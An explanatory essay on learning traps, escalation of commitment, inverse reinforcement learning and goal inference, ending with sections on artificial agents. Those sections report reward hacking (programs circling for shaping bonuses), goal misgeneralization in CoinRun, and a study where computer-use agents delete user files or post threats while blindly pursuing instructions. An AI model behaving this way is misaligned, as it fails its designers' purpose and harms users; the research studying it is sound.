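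Of the 101 players, some learned what a bee was like even when they avoided it, and others found out only by approaching. In a final test, the first group chose correctly 81.5 percent of the time and the second group 71.5 percent. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) describes a later series of experiments in which people still fell into the trap when the researchers changed the task in ways that should have helped. According to *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), about 20 percent of players in that series learned the full rule, while about 45 percent settled on a one-feature rule.

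A simulation in the 2015 paper suggests that people fall into this trap only if they narrow their attention and also get feedback only on what they try, so too little information alone does not explain these players' mistakes. Rich and Gureckis gave one simulated learner feedback only when it approached a bee, and gave another the same amount of feedback on bees picked at random. Only the first fell into the trap, and it avoided the trap when it could not learn to concentrate on some features and neglect others.

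An unlucky start makes the trap more likely. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, used a simpler version with three features. When players learned about every bee, 72 percent followed the right rule at the end and 5 percent followed a one-feature rule. When they learned only about the bees they approached, the figures were 48 and 21 percent. When the researchers arranged the first 24 bees for another group so that a single feature seemed to predict the stings, 43 percent of that group ended up trapped.

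Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, reversed the payoffs, so that most bees were dangerous and only those with the special pair of features were friendly. Far fewer people were trapped. The researchers suggest that losses make people pay more attention. A simpler explanation may be that a player who approaches every spotted bee in this version gets stung by half of them, so she keeps getting evidence against her rule. In the original version, a player following the simple rule avoided spotted bees, so she got no such evidence.

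In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in this sort of task and learned its true structure better, although exploring can lose a player points. An adult who wants to protect her score has less reason to approach a bee she thinks will sting her.

### Getting out of a trap

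More practice does not help someone whose rule keeps her away from the evidence. In two of the three experiments by Budiono and colleagues, no trapped player who kept learning alone found the right rule. Other trapped players watched the choices of a partner, actually a computer program, that followed the right rule, but they could not see whether the partner got stung. About a third of them escaped. When the researchers also told players the partner's rule, 80 percent escaped.

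Players learned much less from a partner who was trapped by the other feature, although that partner approached exactly the bees they were wrongly avoiding. Fewer than 10 percent escaped by watching such a partner, and just over 30 percent escaped when they also knew the partner's rule. More than 15 percent of players who read the other wrong rule adopted it in place of their own. Some players may have thought they could learn nothing from a partner who avoided so many friendly bees.

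The runner could be in a trap like this and also be making excuses. She runs whenever her knee hurts, so she never finds out what two weeks of rest would do. If she won't try resting, she could talk to someone with a similar knee problem who did.

Avoidance is still sometimes the better policy. Suppose a player is 90 percent sure that spotted bees without antennae are dangerous, and that a sting loses her 3 points while honey earns her 1. If she tries one, she can expect to lose 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 points. If these bees turn out to be friendly, she can collect 4 more points from every sixteen bees she meets afterwards. With seven more rounds of sixteen, the chance of learning this is worth 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 points, which is more than the expected loss, so she should try one. With six rounds left, it is worth only 2.4, and she should leave the bee alone. A person who once got sick from a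 wild mushroom can reasonably avoid all wild mushrooms for the rest of her life, because the next mistake might kill her and there are other things to eat.

### More money for a failing division

Some people believe the evidence that a means is failing, but continue with it anyway. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing twenty million dollars of research money between a company's two divisions. The students first read how both divisions had done in the five years since one of them was given ten million dollars. Some students had chosen that division themselves, while others were told that an earlier executive had chosen it.

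| Average given to the division that got the first investment | The student chose it | Someone else chose it |
|---|---|---|
| It did badly | $13.1 million | $9.4 million |
| It did well | $9.2 million | $8.4 million |

In Staw's study, students gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw concluded that they were trying to justify their first decision, and that they had more to justify after each loss. Researchers call this escalation of commitment.

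The students may have had better reasons than this. A student who chose a division had studied the figures and thought it the better prospect, while a student who inherited the choice might have disagreed with it from the start. The first student would be more confident in the division and could sensibly blame the bad results on the economy, as the runner at first could blame the cold. A division might also be failing because it needs more research. The experiment shows that responsibility makes people invest more, but it does not clearly show that they invest too much.

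In 2012, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined the results of several decades of research on escalation. People tended to commit more when they were responsible for the original decision, when they had already spent more on the project, and when failure threatened their view of themselves. It is hard to explain all of this by honest confidence in the project, because a threat to a manager's pride is not evidence that her factory will make money.

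It is not always obvious what kind of mistake such a manager is making. She is weak-willed if she knows that she ought to close the factory but cannot face the meeting, and she has displaced a goal if she has stopped thinking about profit and thinks only about finishing the project. If she would lose her job by closing the factory, she may not be making a mistake.

One remedy is to let someone else decide whether to continue. In 1997, Staw and two colleagues reported that Californian banks were more likely to recognize and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. This fits the idea that people find it hard to give up on their own decisions, though new managers also have a motive to clear out bad loans while they can still blame their predecessors. A less drastic remedy is to ask how else the money could be used. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found in 1986 that people were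 less inclined to continue with a failing project when told what they would give up by continuing.

### Filling a net

To tell reasonable persistence from excessive persistence, we need to know the best policy. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, designed a game in which they could calculate it approximately. Players fill nets with crab, octopus or fish, and earn a reward only when a net is full. On each turn they see how much of each is available. A net can hold only one kind, so a player who switches loses whatever is in it. The amounts drift from turn to turn and sometimes suddenly jump or collapse.

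Suppose a net holds 20 units and a player has 14 units of crab. If she can get 2 units of crab a turn, she needs three more turns to fill the net. If she can get 5 units of octopus a turn, switching would take four turns, because she would have to start again with an empty net. She should stay with crab, although octopus is more plentiful. If crab then falls to 1 unit a turn, she would need six more turns, so she should throw the 14 units away and switch to octopus.

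The researchers compared 30 players with a computer model that simulated how the amounts might change and picked whatever was likely to fill the net soonest. The players chose much as the model did, but they held on to their current goal for too long. This tendency grew stronger as the net filled, even after the researchers accounted for a fuller net being a better reason to stay.

As the players got closer to finishing, they paid less attention to a collapse in what they were collecting, but their attention to a good offer of something else fell much more. In a separate task, they had to remember where pictures of the three kinds of seafood had appeared on a screen. They remembered the kind they were collecting more accurately than the others, although this didn't improve their score. Players with a larger difference in accuracy also held on to their goals for longer, with a correlation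 of about 0.5.

So this sort of persistence may have less to do with pride than Staw thought. The players in the fishing game had nobody to impress and little to justify. They seem to have known how their own project was going but lost sight of the alternatives, much as Simmel thought people lose sight of their ends when they concentrate on the next step.

Brain scans linked the tendency to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. Activity there tracked a player's progress even between decisions, and more strongly in players who persisted too long. To test whether the region helps cause this persistence, the researchers gave the game to 23 people with damage to various parts of the brain. The few with damage to this region were less inclined to persist than the other patients or healthy people of the same age. They filled their nets faster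 than the other patients and about as fast as the healthy people, and they did not seem to choose more randomly. But only four or five patients had damage there, so the result needs repeating with more people.

The results from these patients don't show that commitment is a defect. Holton and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, people spend time and effort when they keep comparing alternatives, and lose something each time they switch. Many rewards come only at the end, so someone who responds to every good offer may never reach them.

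The player with 14 units of crab should compare how much is left to do with starting something else. The usual advice about money already spent is to ignore it and ask whether one would start the project today. That advice would mislead her, because she would not start collecting crab today but is right to finish. Similarly, a student who regrets choosing her doctorate might still do well to complete it if she has six months left, but if she has four years left, the three she has already spent are a poor reason to stay.

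## Inferring what a mistaken agent wants

A student who stays in a doctorate she regrets may be sensibly finishing something nearly done, or she may have forgotten why she started it. Someone who only sees her walk to the library every morning cannot tell which. Similarly, a neighbor who sees the runner limp past every Sunday cannot tell whether the runner loves running more than she cares about her knee, or wants to be well and has a bad idea of how to get there. Psychologists study how people guess each other's goals despite this ambiguity. Computer scientists study it too, because a machine that could infer people's goals could help them without a full description of what they want.

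### Reasoning backwards from actions to goals

In inverse planning, an observer works out how a planner would act if it had each possible goal, then asks which goal best explains what the agent actually did. Bayes' rule combines the answer with how likely each goal was to begin with:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is the chance that an agent with this goal would act this way. Dividing by P(actions) makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

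To calculate a likelihood, the observer needs a model of how the agent chooses. A perfect planner never errs, so if the observer assumed one, a single wrong turn would rule out the true goal. Many researchers therefore use the Boltzmann model, in which the agent chooses better actions more often but sometimes errs at random:

P(*a*) = exp(α*Q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(α*Q*(*b*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is how well things will go for the agent, by its own goals, if it does *a* now. The sum runs over every action *b* it could take. The number α sets how reliable the agent is. If α is 0, it chooses at random, and when α is large, it almost always picks the best action. If α is 1 and the agent has two options, it picks the better one 73 percent of the time when that option's *Q* is one unit higher, and 95 percent of the time when it is three units higher.

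*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists arrived at the same formula from a different assumption, that people choose perfectly but respond to things the observer cannot see, so their choices only look random. The model can work well under either assumption. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied a version of it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes in data they had held back. Taxi drivers know the streets, so their errors are probably small and scattered.

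The model does much worse with someone who makes the same mistake every time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose that by her own standards not smoking is better by one unit, and α is 1. The Boltzmann model then gives her a 27 percent chance of smoking on any one day, and about two chances in a million of smoking ten days in a row. If smoking were better by one unit, the chance of ten days in a row would be about 4 percent. After ten days, an observer who uses the model and started out undecided should therefore put the odds that she prefers to smoke at about 22,000 to 1, and each further day of smoking will make him more confident in that wrong conclusion.

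The woman smokes every day, whereas an erratic person would smoke on some days and not on others. The observer therefore can't explain her smoking by lowering α, which only treats her as more erratic. Random noise is a reasonable model of tripping over a kerb, but a settled mistake has a cause that persists from day to day, so the observer has to include that cause in his model of how she plans.

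### A key wasted on the wrong door

Suppose an agent in a maze wants either a red gem or a yellow one, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. The yellow gem lies in the open. The red gem is behind two locked doors, one after the other. The agent has one key, which it could use on a third door to get two more keys. Instead, it uses the key on the first door to the red gem and reaches only the second locked door.

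The observer's conclusion depends on how far ahead he thinks the agent looks. The likelihoods in this table are only illustrative.

| | Chance of this move if it wants red | Chance of this move if it wants yellow | Probability that it wants red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted planner | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4) = 0.11 |
| Short-sighted planner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86 |

A far-sighted agent that wanted the red gem would hardly ever waste the key, because it then couldn't reach the gem. If it wanted the yellow gem, it wouldn't need the key and would lose nothing by wasting it. A short-sighted agent that wanted the red gem would head for the nearest door in its way. Wasting the key is therefore strong evidence that the agent doesn't want the red gem if we assume it is far-sighted, but strong evidence that it does if we assume it is short-sighted.

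If the observer thinks both kinds of planner equally likely, he has to consider all four combinations of goal and planner. The probability of red is then (0.05 + 0.6) / (0.05 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.57, barely more than before the agent moved. The probability that the agent is short-sighted rises slightly more, to 0.61.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, used mazes like this one to find out how people reason about agents that make mistakes. They compared people's guesses with a model in which an agent can go wrong at three separate steps:

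1. **Goal.** The agent starts with an intended goal. At each moment there is a small chance that it confuses this goal with a similar one or, if it is already confused, that it goes back to the original.
2. **Plan.** When its plan runs out or the world is not as it expected, the agent makes a new plan, but looks only a limited number of steps ahead. It relies on a rough guide to which routes are promising. In the mazes, this guide ignores locked doors.
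3. **Action.** The agent usually does what it planned, but occasionally does something else at random.

An observer can often tell a mistake in acting from a mistake in planning by how long it lasts. Alanqary and colleagues imagine a woman who leaves her house without her keys. If she turns back after one step, she probably just walked a step too far, but if she gets as far as the bus stop, she probably failed to plan.

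The researchers used this model to infer an agent's goals from its actions. An exact calculation would have taken too long, so they simulated a few hundred agents at a time and gave more weight to those that behaved like the observed one. People watched an agent try to reach one of three gems in one experiment, and stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words in the other. The animations paused at intervals so that people could say which goals seemed most likely.

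| | Gems in a maze | Words from blocks |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 20 | 32 |
| People in the analysis | 18 | 27 |
| Action sequences | 16 | 16, of which each person saw 10 |
| Mistakes in the full model | Plans and actions | Goals, plans and actions |
| Correlation with people's judgments | 0.87 | 0.86 |

When an agent in the maze wasted a key on the first door to the red gem, people recognized at once that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never reach it. The full model inferred the same goal. The Boltzmann model shifted towards yellow, because the yellow gem was now the only one the agent could reach without a key. In the other experiment, an agent that wanted to spell "pear" stacked "paer". People recognized this as a misspelling of "pear", but the Boltzmann model favored "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

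Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to match these same people's answers as closely as possible, which overstates how well every model does. The full model still did better than the others under most other settings, but models with only random action errors did slightly better on mazes where the agent took a few false steps. The Boltzmann model also did well on badly planned words, probably because the agent needed only one or two moves to undo the mistake. Treating a mistake as noise seems to work well enough when the mistake is brief.

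People could also infer a goal without being able to describe what had gone wrong. When the researchers asked afterwards, 81 percent noticed a mistake in a maze and 70 percent noticed one in a word. But they correctly identified mistaken actions in the block experiment only 20 percent of the time.

The model's mistaken goals are temporary mix-ups, such as a misspelling, and are very different from goal displacement. With the settings that best fit the block experiment, a confused agent has a one in five chance of recovering at each step, so its confusion lasts five steps on average and has about a 1 percent chance of lasting more than twenty. If an observer applied this model to a woman who had pursued a target of twenty miles a week for months, he would conclude that she had wanted the miles all along. To represent her, he would need a model in which an agent adopts one goal for the sake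 of another and then tends to keep it.

### The donut store and the café

Evans and colleagues modeled two more lasting sources of error: false beliefs, and preferences that change as a temptation gets closer. Their agents value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, with the value falling steeply at first and then more slowly. Such an agent may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

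Suppose a woman divides the value of anything *d* minutes away by 1 + *d*. With no delay, a donut is worth 6 to her and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. When the donut store is five minutes away and the café seven, the donut is worth 6/6 = 1 and the meal 10/8 = 1.25, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donut is worth 6 and the meal, still two minutes away, is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3. She goes in and eats the donut.

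Evans and colleagues call her naive if she does not predict this. She has a false belief about her own future choices, so she takes a route that will not get her to the café. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences predicts what she will do at the door and takes a longer way round. An observer who assumes that agents plan well, with a little noise, will find both routes odd, since neither is a sensible way to get to whichever place the agent likes best.

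The researchers' program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and degrees of impatience, and calculates how well each explains an agent's path. In one test, an agent went to the donut store twice and took the long way to the café once. Although she chose donuts more often, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because the detour makes most sense as an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent also chose the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

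When 71 people explained similar trips in their own words, without being told what the agent knew, they suggested false beliefs more often than temptation. Some supposed that the agent had not known about a nearer donut store, or had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The program also ranked false beliefs above temptation, because temptation explains these paths only if the values of the donut and the meal fall within a narrow range.

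### Landing on an imaginary moon

A person can also be wrong about what her own actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer such beliefs by watching people perform tasks with known goals. They look for beliefs about what each action does that would make those people's choices close to optimal. Assuming the same people keep these beliefs, the researchers can then interpret their actions when their goals are unknown.

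The researchers tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, where the forces are weaker. The researchers then had a computer work out, at each moment, where the player's action would have taken the craft in the slower game and choose the action that would take it there in the real one. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

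The help worked, but that does not prove that players believed the game was slower than it was. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too late would make similar mistakes. Reddy and colleagues accept that people may know how the world works and still plan with a simplified version of it, because the real one is too complicated to think through in time.

The method also needs several known tasks. If the researchers watched a player head for only one landing site, they could explain any action by supposing that she thought it would take her there. In simulations, a rival method that tried to learn goals and beliefs together, without any known tasks, did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

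### Four explanations of a Sunday run

That failure may not have been due to a flaw in the rival method. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that nobody can separate a person's goals from her irrationality by observing her behavior alone. They imagine an observer who knows what she would do in every possible situation. The observer wants to split this behavior into her goals and a "planner", which is everything that turns those goals into actions, including her biases.

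Suppose the runner's knee is either fine or swollen, and she runs in both cases. Here are four ways to split her behavior:

| What she wants | How she plans | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| To be healthy | Well, except that she ignores her knee | Get her to rest when it swells |
| To run, whatever the state of her knee | Perfectly | Let her run |
| Nothing | She runs regardless of what she wants | Nothing would help or harm her |
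| To be unhealthy | She aims at the opposite of what she wants, and ignores her knee | Make her knee worse |

All four predict the same behavior on every day of her life, so watching her for another hundred Sundays won't help the observer choose between them. The list is also incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any goal, some planner leads from the goal to the behavior. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the goal and simply produce the behavior.

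Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple theories, as scientists do, does not help rule out the last two explanations. Most people would reject both as absurd, and the idea that a woman carefully aims at the opposite of what she wants does seem too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

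Any explanation has to reproduce the runner's behavior, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behavior. The second and third explanations need little more than that. The program for the second awards a point for whatever she does and none for anything else, and the program for the third lists what she does. The first explanation has to define health and specify which biases she has and when each operates. If its program is longer, a preference for simplicity counts against it.

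Suppose the sensible explanation takes 125 bits, and the explanation that she does exactly what she wants takes 105. A standard way to favor simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit. The 20 extra bits would make the sensible explanation about a million times less likely than the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue at length, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. Biases are full of detail. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can change how much she will pay for something, and the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as a bias also depends on who is judging. People in America and India explain the same behavior differently, and the same person may change her mind about what is rational after hearing an argument. The behavior itself contains none of this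 information, so the program has to include it separately.

Even if they are wrong about this, the fourth explanation remains. It is the first explanation with a minus sign placed before both the goal and the planner. This adds almost nothing to the program, so the observer cannot use simplicity to determine whether she wants to be healthy or the opposite. Acting on the wrong answer can do serious harm. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, some goal that fits the behavior would make his help at least half as bad as the worst he could have done.

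One could avoid this problem by choosing a strange programming language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character, but one would already have to know which explanation was sensible to choose that language.

Researchers had long known that a milder problem arises even with perfectly rational agents. A traveler who gains a point for each step towards home and loses one for each step away will take the same route as one who cares only about arriving. Observers can usually reduce this ambiguity by watching the agent in an environment that works differently. According to Rawat and Rust, Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify a rational agent's rewards, apart from a constant. This doesn't work for the runner, because all four explanations predict the same behavior in every environment. Economists who infer preferences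 from choices avoid the problem only by assuming something close to the second explanation from the start.

### Added assumptions and other data

People guess each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as well as to computers, so people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as acting reasonably. Suppose the runner says she regrets having gone out. Her statement is more behavior, and the fourth explanation can cover it if she also says the opposite of what she feels. But an observer can rule that out by assuming that people are usually sincere about their regrets, a mild assumption that most of us would make without noticing.

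The models in the gem and donut experiments contain similar assumptions. Their designers gave them short lists of possible goals and mistakes, and no agent in them aims at the opposite of what it wants. The models reach sensible conclusions because of these assumptions, so their success is not an objection to the theorem.

Another option is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he does have them. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects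 to lose. We would still have to know that the part of the code labeled as her chance of winning really represents that, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

A third reply is to collect behavior from people whose goals we already know, as Reddy and colleagues did. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports an attempt to learn a person's whole way of planning from data, without naming a bias beforehand. Learning the planner was more accurate than assuming the wrong bias, but the researchers lost far more accuracy than they gained because they had to use the kind of approximate planner that a computer can learn.

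In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to infer goals directly from behavior, without modeling the planner. The network learns from many examples of behavior, each paired with the goal behind it. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the target. The network inferred the task well enough for a new robot to cover 82 percent of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90 percent for a robot that had the true goal. Methods that imitate the demonstrations made no progress.

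The network coped better with consistent mistakes than with random ones. An observer who knows that an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its target can work out the target exactly, whereas noise permanently destroys information. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case in which a mistake reveals more than good judgment would. A rational agent keeps away from a hole no matter which of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from its caution which one that is. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Consistent mistakes are a problem for the Boltzmann model, but they can be very informative to an observer who knows what the mistake is.

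The method works only if the new behavior is of the same kind as the examples and someone knows the goals in those examples. This is easy with a robot arm, since the researchers chose its targets. To use the method on the runner, they would need records of many people who ran on bad knees and of what each person really wanted. They could ask those people, but that would assume that people who have lost sight of their goals can still report them.

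Observers who assume the wrong kind of mistake can badly misjudge what an agent wants. Schwarzer and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showing that the Boltzmann model reliably identifies what is best for an agent only if the agent takes the best action more often than any other, which the runner with the swollen knee does not do. In 2023, Joey Hong and colleagues found that in some settings even a tiny error in the model of an agent's behavior can produce an enormous error about its goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the standard models can mislead an observer who is wrong about how much the agent cares about the future or about what its actions lead to.

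### Agents that are still learning

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found in their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* that work on identifying irrational agents was limited and usually relied on restrictive assumptions. This is still broadly true in 2026, though researchers now know much more precisely what each assumption allows them to infer.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that does not yet know what it likes, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. The paper first assumes only that her choices improve, so that her average loss compared with always choosing the best film shrinks to zero. An observer can then find her favorite by predicting that she likes whatever she chose last, but he cannot learn how she feels about the rest. If she watches only thrillers,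 she may hate everything else, or she may like all films equally and have picked thrillers for no reason.

The observer can learn more if the viewer chooses as in the Boltzmann model and her estimates of what she likes become accurate over time, because she will still sometimes watch her second and third choices. If α is 1 and she eventually watches thrillers twice as often as comedies, she likes thrillers more by log 2, or about 0.7 units.

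Both assumptions require that she eventually gets things right, so they do not fit the player who avoids every spotted bee, or the diner who gave up on a good restaurant after one poor meal. An observer who copied their latest choices would copy their mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the Boltzmann model does not capture the limits of human reasoning, since it requires a person to estimate perfectly how good each option is. They leave modeling more realistic learners to future work.

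*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) widens the range of goals an observer can consider. It describes a robot system that infers a person's intention from a few demonstrations, assuming that she plans with limited resources. The system writes each possible intention as a short computer program, which can include smaller goals and their order, so it does not need a fixed list of goals like the three gems or five words. Such a program could perhaps represent a secondary goal that no longer serves the primary one, but the system treats the smaller goals as parts of what the person is trying to do.

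An observer may also be able to predict what an agent will do without knowing its goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what range of actions an agent might take in a new situation, given all the pictures of the world that fit its past behavior. Rawat and Rust report that economists can make some predictions about the effects of a new policy even when several sets of preferences fit the data. The runner's neighbor can predict that she will go out next Sunday whichever of the four explanations is true. He would need to know which one is true to predict what she would do if he hid her shoes.

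## The same errors in artificial agents

The neighbor has to guess why the runner started running, but the designers of an artificial agent usually know what they built it to do. They can also read a record of its actions, change one fact in the record and run the agent again from that point, so they can tell apart some errors that look alike in people. But an agent's goal can differ from its designers' goal, so we also have to ask whose goal the agent is failing to reach.

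### A bonus worth more than the finish

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Suppose a program gets a reward of 10 for reaching a finish line. It rarely gets there by moving at random, so its designer adds a bonus of 1 for every visit to a checkpoint three steps before the finish. The program discounts later rewards by a factor γ of 0.95, so each step of waiting makes a reward count for 5 percent less.

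When the program arrives at the checkpoint, it can go on to the finish, or it can step away and come back every two steps for another bonus:

- Finishing is worth 1 + 0.95³ × 10 ≈ 9.6.
- Circling forever is worth 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3.

So the best policy is to circle and never finish. If the designer cut the bonus to 0.9, finishing would be worth about 9.5 and circling about 9.2. But if the checkpoint were six steps from the finish instead of three, circling would be better even with the smaller bonus.

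In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that is safe at any size. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the program moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

in addition to its ordinary reward. Suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0. The program earns 0.95 by arriving at the checkpoint and loses 1 by leaving it a step later. Discounted by one step, that loss is also worth 0.95, so the visit earns nothing overall. Finishing is now worth about 8.6 and circling is worth 0.

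Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain why such bonuses cancel along any path. Over three steps, they add up to

(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + γ²(γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)) = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, multiplied by the same power of γ, so only the potentials at the two ends remain. The program cannot change where it started, and discounting shrinks the last term towards zero as the path gets longer. The bonuses therefore change the value of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and his colleagues also proved that no other kind of added bonus preserves the best policy in every environment.

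Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) gives an example without discounting. Each step has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for each step towards a goal. A step forward and a step back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so a program can collect any amount of reward by going back and forth. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the two steps total −2, as they did before the designer changed the rewards.

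This happened in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their program had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point. The runner's log has the same fault, since the four miles she ran on Sunday raise her total and the swelling in her knee doesn't lower it.

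### Whose goal is primary

The circling program is not mistaken about its end, because its only standard is the sum of the rewards it is given, and it gets more by circling. The designer made the mistake. Her primary goal was for the program to finish, and she added the bonus to help it do so, but the bonus keeps it from finishing.

The program has not displaced a goal, even if it has the primary goal too because finishing is worth 10 to it. It gives up the finish for something worth more to it, like the runner who has honestly come to prefer the hills.

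Designers sometimes train a program with added bonuses, such as a reward for reaching a checkpoint, and then use it where there are none. If the program is still learning, it will keep circling back to the checkpoint until the value it has stored for it falls, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever. This is a mistake by the measure of the reward it now receives. If the program has stopped learning, it may circle forever, and nothing in it will register the loss. We can say that it fails its designer's purpose in that case, but it is hard to say that it fails a purpose of its own.

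### The coin and the wall

A designer can also choose the right reward and still get an agent that pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

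The paper distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck on the way. This agent got past the obstacles competently but went to the wrong place. During training, an agent aiming for the coin and one aiming for the wall would have earned the same reward, so training did not favor either.

The agent still picked up many coins that lay on its route. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 56 percent for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent trained in the standard way jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. An agent trained by another method went back for the coin in the same situation.

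The trained agent has not displaced a goal, because nothing suggests that it ever wanted the coin as distinct from the end of the level. Its behavior could also be that of an agent that wants the coin and believes coins are always next to walls. Either way, more varied training helps. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere in a level.

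### Doing what the user said

The CoinRun agents learned a single game from scratch. Many newer agents use language models, which have learned from large amounts of text, and take their goals from instructions in words. Some of these agents operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested such agents for what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks with ordinary-looking instructions, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior, and ran nine models on them in a simulated desktop. They used another language model to judge from the record of each run whether the agent had set out to do something undesirable and whether it had finished. On 48 records that people also labeled, its judgments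 matched the human labels about 94 percent of the time.

| Pattern | Example | Set out to do it | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Posts the text of a file as a comment, although the text is a death threat | 81% | 53% |
| Guessing when the request is unclear | Runs one of two scripts without reading it and deletes the user's files | 74% | 43% |
| Pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal | "Protects" private files by letting anyone read and change them | 87% | 29% |

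Across the tasks, the agents set out to do something undesirable 81 percent of the time and finished doing it 41 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4 set out to do so least often, at 63 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, at 96 percent. Two small models finished only about a fifth of the tasks, which Shayegani and colleagues attribute to a lack of skill, since both set out to do them more than 80 percent of the time. These rates do not measure how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced this behavior. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

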